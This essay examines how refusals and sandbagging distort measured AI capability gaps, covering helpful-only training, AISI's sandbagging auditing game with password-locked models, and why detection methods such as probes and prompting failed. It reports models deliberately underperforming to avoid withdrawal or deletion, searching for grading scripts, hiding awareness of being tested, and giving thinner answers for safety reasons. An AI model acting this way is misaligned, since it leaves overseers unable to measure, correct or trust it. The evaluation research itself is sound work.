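Anthropic argues that this hesitation had little effect on its conclusions. In the June transcripts, the model generally completed the task even after expressing concern, and disclosed the limits of its work. Experts talking to it could have noticed any reluctance and worked around it. Several of the most important tests also had harmless subjects, which gave no reason for hesitation.

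The last point is the strongest, because it doesn't rely on interpreting the model's reasoning. But it doesn't cover the automated tests with harmful subjects, where even a few refusals could matter. If a model would score 0.80 without refusals but refuses 4% of the work and gets no credit for it, its score falls to about 0.77. Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on the first virology task. There is no evidence that refusals lowered its score, and Anthropic's explanation about short answers may well be right. A published refusal count for each test would show how much refusals could have contributed.

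### What else the training changes

Training a model never to refuse can change other behavior. The 2026 experiments tested helpful-only versions of three Claude models, a helpful-only model called Jinx based on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, and an abliterated Qwen model (one edited to suppress refusals). Jinx's answers to ordinary questions sometimes recommended crimes or expressed a wish for world domination. Answers from the helpful-only Claude Sonnet 4 occasionally expressed a wish for fewer restrictions. Most of the models also went along with users who described delusions.

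To test whether the training was responsible, the researchers made helpful-only versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models. They trained the models on examples of compliance with harmful requests, rewarded further compliance, and added mathematics problems to preserve general ability. The resulting models had many of the same faults. When they replaced the harmful examples with the same amount of harmless data, the models didn't become noticeably misaligned, so the compliance data seems to have been the cause.

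The faults depend on the training method, though. In a second set of experiments, the researchers wrote a description of a coherent helpful-only character and trained the models on questions about it, in some cases adding synthetic documents based on the description. These models were less misaligned and much less likely to express regret after giving harmful answers. They still tended to validate delusions, and those trained on synthetic documents were more likely to deliberately underperform on arithmetic when doing well would conflict with a goal in their instructions.

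OpenAI's helpful-only GPT-4o had milder problems. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 7% of its answers counted as misaligned, all in a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. Anthropic audited its helpful-only Mythos 5 in about 1,450 automated investigations and reported that it rarely took harmful actions on its own initiative, much like the final version. But it was less consistent, often acknowledging that an AI shouldn't help with a request and then helping anyway.

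None of these studies measured whether the training reduced knowledge of biology or skill with tools, so they bear only indirectly on the measured gap. The most relevant fault may be agreeableness. An agent that goes along with whatever it hears may also accept a flawed plan, which does more harm on a long task than on a standalone question. There is a hint of this in the September red teaming, where the helpful-only Mythos 5.1 gave experts overly optimistic plans, dismissed real obstacles until challenged, and presented guesses as established figures. Anthropic also saw some of these problems in the final model, but thinks they "may be more pronounced" in the helpful-only version. If so, the final model could do more on open-ended work than the test showed.

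### An earlier and perhaps weaker model

Anthropic's helpful-only versions also tend to come from earlier in training, presumably because trials with human participants have to start before the final model is ready. Anthropic reported that its novice trial of Claude Sonnet 4 used an earlier snapshot "that was likely less capable". Participants with that snapshot scored 42% on their plans, compared with 63% for those with Claude Opus 4 and 25% with only the internet. Some of the 21-point difference between the two Claude models may therefore be due to the snapshot's age.

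An earlier snapshot could lack some of the training that teaches a model to use tools and stay on track over many steps. This would lower its scores more on agentic tasks than on knowledge tests. Suppose a final model's true scores are 80% on a knowledge test and 60% on an agentic task, and an earlier helpful-only version scores 79% and 50% without refusing anything. The gap between the two scores is 20 points for the final model but 29 for the helpful-only version, so a tester who assumed that removing refusals was enough would overstate the final model's gap by nine points.

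Anthropic hasn't reported how much agent training its helpful-only models receive, so the size of this effect is unknown. The Claude 4 result on the first virology task shows that a final model can outscore its helpful-only versions despite its safety training, but it doesn't show why. The final models may have had more training of every kind, or the training against refusals may have damaged the helpful-only models, as editing seems to have damaged the Llama derivative that David and Gervais tested.

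### What outside testers receive

Some outside testers get access to helpful-only models. For the Claude 4 models, biosecurity specialists at the consulting firm Deloitte spent three days with both the helpful-only and standard versions. In its June and September 2026 cards, Anthropic writes that outside evaluators may test a model with harmlessness training, without it, or in both forms. Anthropic doesn't always state which form a particular group received.

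Other arrangements remove only the filters. The GPT-5.5 version that SecureBio tested this way still refused some attempts at Screening Evasion, and the OpenAI models that AISI tested may also have been able to refuse. A helpful-only version would have made it easier for both groups to tell whether a model was unable or unwilling to do a task, as long as that version was as capable as the model being released.

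Researchers without such an agreement usually have to use the public service. Liu and colleagues, for example, got too few answers from Claude Opus 4 to score it on Screening Evasion, although Anthropic had reported results for the model in May 2025 on an earlier SecureBio test of the same skill. In that test, Claude Opus 4 could design fragments that either assembled correctly or evaded screening, but never both. The two tests may differ in detail, but only the developer could publish an estimate of the model's ability.

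Jailbreaks can partly substitute for helpful-only models, although they can also lower performance. Researchers can train refusals out of open-weight models themselves, but like developers, they then have to check that the model still works properly.

### Testing several versions

No single version of a model is reliable on every test, so developers can test several versions and keep the best result for each task. Anthropic did this for its internal report on the Claude 4 models. The score comes from the final version where refusals are rare and from the helpful-only version where they are common. This method is cautious for decisions about safeguards because it treats the model as capable of anything that any version could do.

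Taking the highest score from several versions of a model is less suitable for measuring the gap between knowledge tests and agentic tasks. The highest score is partly luck, and luck raises it more on noisier tests. Suppose that five versions are equally capable, and that chance typically moves a score by 3 points on a knowledge test and 8 points on an agentic task (one standard deviation). On average, the best of the five scores will be about 3.5 points too high on the knowledge test and 9.3 points too high on the agentic task, so the measured gap will be about six points too small, even if no version refuses anything. The best scores can also come from different versions, so the gap may describe a combination of abilities that no single model has.

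Developers would avoid both problems by publishing every model version's score on every test, with refusal counts. Readers could then compare knowledge and agentic scores from the same version.

Tests that neither version refuses, such as Anthropic's RNA and protein tasks or benign twins like those in AgentHarm, could also show how much their abilities differ. Suppose the final model scores 70% on benign twins and the helpful-only version scores 62%, while on the matching harmful tasks the final model scores 30% because it refuses many of them and the helpful-only version scores 60%. The 60% is a much better estimate of the final model's ability than the 30%, but it is probably about eight points too low. If the helpful-only version falls equally short on both sets, the final model could have reached about 68% on the harmful tasks without refusals.

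## Sandbagging: underperformance without an open refusal

Helpful-only training removes most open refusals, but a model can still underperform without refusing. If it deliberately picks a wrong option on a knowledge test or submits a poor plan on an agentic task, the result looks like inability and is not counted as a refusal.

The corrections for refusals don't help with sandbagging. Suppose a model's true scores are 80% on a knowledge test and 60% on an agentic task, but it deliberately fails half of the agentic tasks it could have done. If it refuses nothing, its raw score, its score on answered items, and both bounds are all 30%. The measured gap is 50 points instead of 20, and readers can't tell from the published figures that anything is wrong. The bounds are valid only if the model did its best on every item it answered.

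### Underperforming on request

In the first experiments, researchers told or trained models to do badly. For *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij and colleagues prompted language models to do worse on WMDP while keeping up their scores on general questions. They also trained "password-locked" models, which hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. These experiments showed that models could sandbag selectively, but not that any model would do so without being told or trained to.

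Deliberate failure can show up on a forced-choice test as a score below chance. A model that doesn't know the answers scores about as well as chance. To score significantly lower, it has to recognize the right answers and avoid them, and forced-choice scoring rules out refusal as the cause. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) took this idea from clinical neuropsychology and tested it on small models told to sandbag. The models favored certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. In a follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Llama-3-8B gave 57.9% of its answers to options E and F, which would get at most a third if answers were spread evenly.

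A model that picks answers by position scores near chance if the right answers are spread evenly across positions, just like a model that knows nothing. Its lopsided choice of letters is a clue to sandbagging, but a more capable model could imitate a normal spread.

### Two teams and five models

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether investigators could find sandbagging without knowing where to look. A red team of researchers from AISI and FAR.AI, an AI safety organization, prepared five models and chose the tests. A blue team from AISI then had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which tests. To win, it had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to every sandbagging model and at most 50% to every benign one, with evidence that a referee could follow.

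The red team trained two of the models, both from Llama-3.3-70B, to sandbag by imitating the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B unless the prompt contained a password. With the password, each sandbagger had to score at least ten points higher on at least one test, which showed that it had the ability. The benign models could score no more than five points below the models they were trained from. The red team also gave some models odd habits as decoys.

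| Model | What the red team made | Blue team's probability of sandbagging, phase one → phase two |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on many tests | 25% → 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on one agentic task, with Baobab's habits | 93% → 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, overuses double negatives and repeats answer options | 92% → 92% |
| Maple | Benign, switches languages while reasoning | 91% → 49% |
| Yew | Benign copy of Llama-3.1-8B, padded to look larger | 95% → 95% |

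The five tests included two question tests, GPQA Diamond and the reasoning problems of BIG-Bench Hard, and a programming test, BigCodeBench. The other two were agentic. In Intercode CTF, a model uses a command line and Python to find hidden text in 78 security challenges. In the other, it plays tic-tac-toe through tools against a perfect opponent.

In phase one, the blue team spent 160 person-hours without being able to train the models and classified one of the five correctly. It wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Its one correct verdict, that Oak was sandbagging, was still partly mistaken. The team was more confident that Oak was sandbagging on BIG-Bench Hard (92%), where it wasn't, than on Intercode CTF (75%), where it was. The team's probabilities may be exaggerated, because the rules rewarded confident accusations. In phase two, it had another 80 person-hours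 and could train the models, but classified only two of the five correctly. Random guessing would get 2.5 right on average.

The blue team could compare every model with Llama-3.1-8B, which it knew to be honest, but it didn't know that Yew was also Llama-3.1-8B. It wrongly expected Yew to be more capable, so ordinary mistakes such as repeating a failed command looked suspicious.

### Ten methods

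The researchers tried ten methods, three of them (marked with an asterisk) only after the game, when they knew which models were sandbagging.

| Method | What it involves | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript analysis | People and AI tools look for strange mistakes | Missed Cedar, false alarms on benign models |
| Prompting | Trying different prompts and looking for higher scores | Unreliable, many false alarms |
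| User persona attacks | Having the model write prompts and user messages that might incriminate it | Sandbaggers gave themselves away no more than benign models |
| Deception probes | Classifying internal activations as honest or deceptive | Flagged Cedar but not Oak, decoy habits caused false alarms |
| Sandbagging probes* | The same, trained on a model told to sandbag | About as useful as deception probes |
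| Fuzzing* | Adding random noise to the model's parameters | Small, inconsistent gains |
| Sparse autoencoders* | Breaking activations down into interpretable features | Some suspicious features, unclear whether they would have helped |
| On-distribution training | Training on one correct demonstration from the same test | Restored full performance in both sandbaggers, some false alarms |
| Cross-distribution training | Training on one test and measuring scores on another | Worked on Cedar, failed on Oak |
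| Anti-refusal training | Training the model to answer harmful requests | No gains, and most scores fell |

Most of the blue team's mistakes in phase one came from prompting. The team tried sixteen system prompts and worked examples, expecting sandbaggers to improve more than honest models. Some of the prompts, such as Bible verses, should have helped no model. But benign models often improved as much as the sandbaggers or more, sometimes with irrelevant prompts, and Cedar gained less than Yew. Different benign models responded to different prompts, so the trusted model was a poor guide to how much a benign model would normally gain. Sixteen prompts on the game's 21 pairs of model and test would also make 336 comparisons, too many to test each one thoroughly, and some would show a large gain by luck.

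Anti-refusal training cut refusals almost to zero, but neither sandbagger's scores improved. A helpful-only model that developers rely on could therefore still sandbag, and counting refusals would not reveal it. Earlier studies had recovered hidden ability through training, but Taylor and colleagues point out that those studies often used training examples much closer to the tests.

### Why one demonstration worked, and why it caused false alarms

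For on-distribution training, the blue team took one transcript of a stronger Claude model solving a problem from the test. The team trained the suspect model on that transcript many times and kept the version that scored highest. This always raised Cedar's scores above what it scored with its password. After the game, the same method raised Oak's score on Intercode CTF by about 35 points.

A single transcript can't teach a model much chemistry or computer security. The most likely explanation is that the sandbaggers already had the ability and only needed to stop imitating the smaller model on that kind of problem. This is an inference from the size of the gains, as the experiment didn't trace what changed inside the models.

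A test can also fail to bring out an honest model's ability. A demonstration may show the model the expected format, a better way to use a tool or how long to keep trying. With demonstrations, Baobab gained ten points on GPQA Diamond, and the trusted model gained ten on part of BIG-Bench Hard. The most extreme case was tic-tac-toe, where most models rose to nearly 100%. The opponent always answers the same moves in the same way, so a model could win by repeating the demonstrated game.

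Even when a model is sandbagging, the gain from training doesn't measure how much. The password raised Oak's score on Intercode CTF by 13 points, while training raised it by about 35, so most of the gain from training probably came from something other than undoing the sandbagging. Keeping the highest-scoring version can also inflate the result by chance.

False alarms matter less to someone who only wants to measure the capability gap, because they want the model's best score regardless of what was lowering it. AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* still treats detection as important, since sandbagging could be a sign of other deception. To measure the gap fairly, testers would have to train the model for both tests. If they trained it only for the agentic task, an honest model could gain ten points there, which would shrink the gap by ten.

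The method requires permission to train the model, which outside testers often lack, and a correct demonstration, which may not exist for open-ended work. It may also work less well on a model that sandbags for reasons of its own, because such a model might perform well when it suspects it is being trained and sandbag otherwise.

### Question tests and agentic tasks

The model Oak sandbagged only when its prompt listed tools in the usual layout, so its results on question tests did not reveal the sandbagging. Training Oak on a reasoning problem raised its score on that kind of problem by seven points but did not raise its score on Intercode CTF. Subtracting Oak's agentic score from a question score would give a gap about 13 points too large.

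For a model that sandbags broadly, the best figures come from a practice round before the main game. One of the models in that round, Beren, also imitated Llama-3.1-8B unless it got a password:

| Test | Score while sandbagging | Score with the password | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercode CTF (agentic) | 29% | 46% | 17 |
| ARC Challenge (questions) | 62% | 75% | 13 |
| GPQA Diamond (questions) | 20% | 32% | 12 |
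| GSM8K (questions) | 81% | 86% | 5 |
| MMLU (questions) | 58% | 62% | 4 |

Sandbagging lowered Beren's score most on the agentic task, so it widened the measured gap between that task and each of the four question tests, by 4 to 13 points. The gap with MMLU was 29 points while Beren was sandbagging and 16 when it was given the password. But this is only one model, and its losses depend on how much weaker the model it imitated was on each test. Even with the password, Beren also scored below the original model's 82% on MMLU.

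Sandbagging leaves different evidence in knowledge tests than in agentic tasks. A test question produces an answer and perhaps some reasoning, and both can look like an honest attempt. When Cedar was asked to count the musical instruments in a list, it answered 8 instead of 11, with reasoning much like the smaller model's. Crude sandbagging is easier to spot. In the practice round, a model trained on the output of a model told to underperform sometimes made errors that were obviously intentional.

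An agentic run leaves many actions to inspect, but there are many plausible ways to fail. The blue team noticed that Oak repeatedly made failed tool calls on Intercode CTF, which was one of the ways it sandbagged. Llama-3.1-8B made similar mistakes without sandbagging, so the team was only moderately suspicious. Because agents often fail by making bad tool calls and wasting time, sandbagging is probably harder to detect in an agentic run than in a knowledge test, despite the extra evidence. This is a guess, because the game didn't compare the two formats directly. Oak was the game's only agent-specific sandbagger, and the blue team ran out of time before it could train models on tasks with tools.

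Some detection methods may also work less well on agentic tasks. A model can fail a security challenge without stating anything false, so the red team expected deception probes to be less useful there. On tic-tac-toe, the probes tended to indicate more deception when Cedar played correctly than when it blundered. Fuzzing requires many repeated runs, which takes a lot of compute when each run is long.

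A task that requires working code may make sandbagging harder. In *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026), models wrote in their reasoning that they intended to sandbag, then produced correct code anyway. The paper suggests that tests with structured outputs may be more reliable than multiple-choice questions. But models can be trained to sandbag on coding tasks too. Another sandbagger from the practice round scored 41% on BigCodeBench without its password and 54% with it.

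To find out whether a model tends to sandbag without being trained to, testers need to know how well it performs when it tries. *Propensities Please* (2026) addresses this with 135 harmless data-analysis tasks, which an agent has no safety reason to fail. The agent is told in the prompt that high scores reveal an ability to falsify research, and that a model which scores too high will have capabilities removed. A drop in the score would show that the model is willing to sandbag when it believes this story, but not that it has done so on a real test of dangerous capabilities.

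### What Anthropic found in its own tests

In May 2025, Anthropic staff used an older Claude model to help them read a sample of transcripts from tests of the Claude 4 models' AI research, cybersecurity and weapons-related abilities. For several tasks, they also regenerated the reasoning after telling the model being tested that neither users nor Anthropic employees could see it. They found no reasoning about hiding abilities from the company.

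The helpful-only model showed a milder form of holding back on a test about making influenza virus. In about 2% of the transcripts with extended reasoning, it planned to give less detailed answers for safety reasons. If it didn't mention this in its answers, a grader would see only thin answers, much like partial compliance in AgentHarm. Even if all those answers had scored zero, the model's score would have fallen by about two points.

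Apollo Research, which Anthropic hired to test an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4, found that the snapshot could sandbag. It deliberately underperformed after learning during the test that a high score would lead to its withdrawal or the removal of the ability being tested. The snapshot was unusually obedient to harmful instructions, a problem Anthropic later reduced. There are no results for the final model on the same tests.

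In September 2026, Anthropic reported checking 800 randomly chosen transcripts for sandbagging. Of these, 500 came from the helpful-only Mythos 5.1 on automated biology and chemistry tests, and 300 came from Mythos 5.1 on automated cybersecurity tests. An AI grader gave none of them more than 1 out of 10 for considering or carrying out sandbagging. Only one transcript stood out as strange, with a malformed tool call followed by gibberish.

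If the grader recognized every case of sandbagging, finding none in 500 transcripts would mean, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 0.6% of attempts involve it. But transcript analysis failed to detect Cedar's sandbagging. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 is among its best models at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. However, the red team had to train Cedar specifically to sandbag without a trace, and Taylor and colleagues think current models probably couldn't do so reliably without such training. Anthropic's checks therefore make crude or frequent sandbagging unlikely, but they provide little evidence about skilled sandbagging. Training the model on a correct demonstration from each test would be a stronger check.

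### Knowing about a test and doing badly on it

A model can sandbag only on tests if it recognizes them, and recent models often do. But a model that recognizes a test may still perform as well as it can, so recognition alone isn't evidence of underperformance.

Anthropic looked for awareness of being tested in an audit of Claude Mythos 5.2's behavior, not its capabilities. An AI judge with access to readouts of the model's internal state concluded that this awareness had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives almost no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the model's behavior changed.

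Evaluation awareness can have the opposite effect from the one a sandbagging theory would predict. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported that suppressing this awareness made covert harmful behavior more common, so awareness had made the models look better behaved. He also described models that searched for the grading script and reasoned about what the grader would reward, which could raise a capability score. Anthropic flagged a set of transcripts as concerning, mostly from an early snapshot of Mythos 5.1. In some of them, the model seemed to think it was in a fake test of whether it would refuse, and it complied anyway. That kind of awareness would lower the refusal count and probably raise an agentic score.

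Transcripts can't show how common evaluation awareness is, because models often don't mention it. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in its pre-deployment tests, several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that awareness is more common than the company believes.

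Evidence of sandbagging has to show that a model scored below its ability. IAPS describes a model that worked out all the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. Its correct answers prove that it could have scored higher. When a model leaves no such answers, testers could suppress or strengthen its awareness of being tested, as in the experiments Hobbhahn described, and check whether its scores change on the same knowledge test and the same agentic task.
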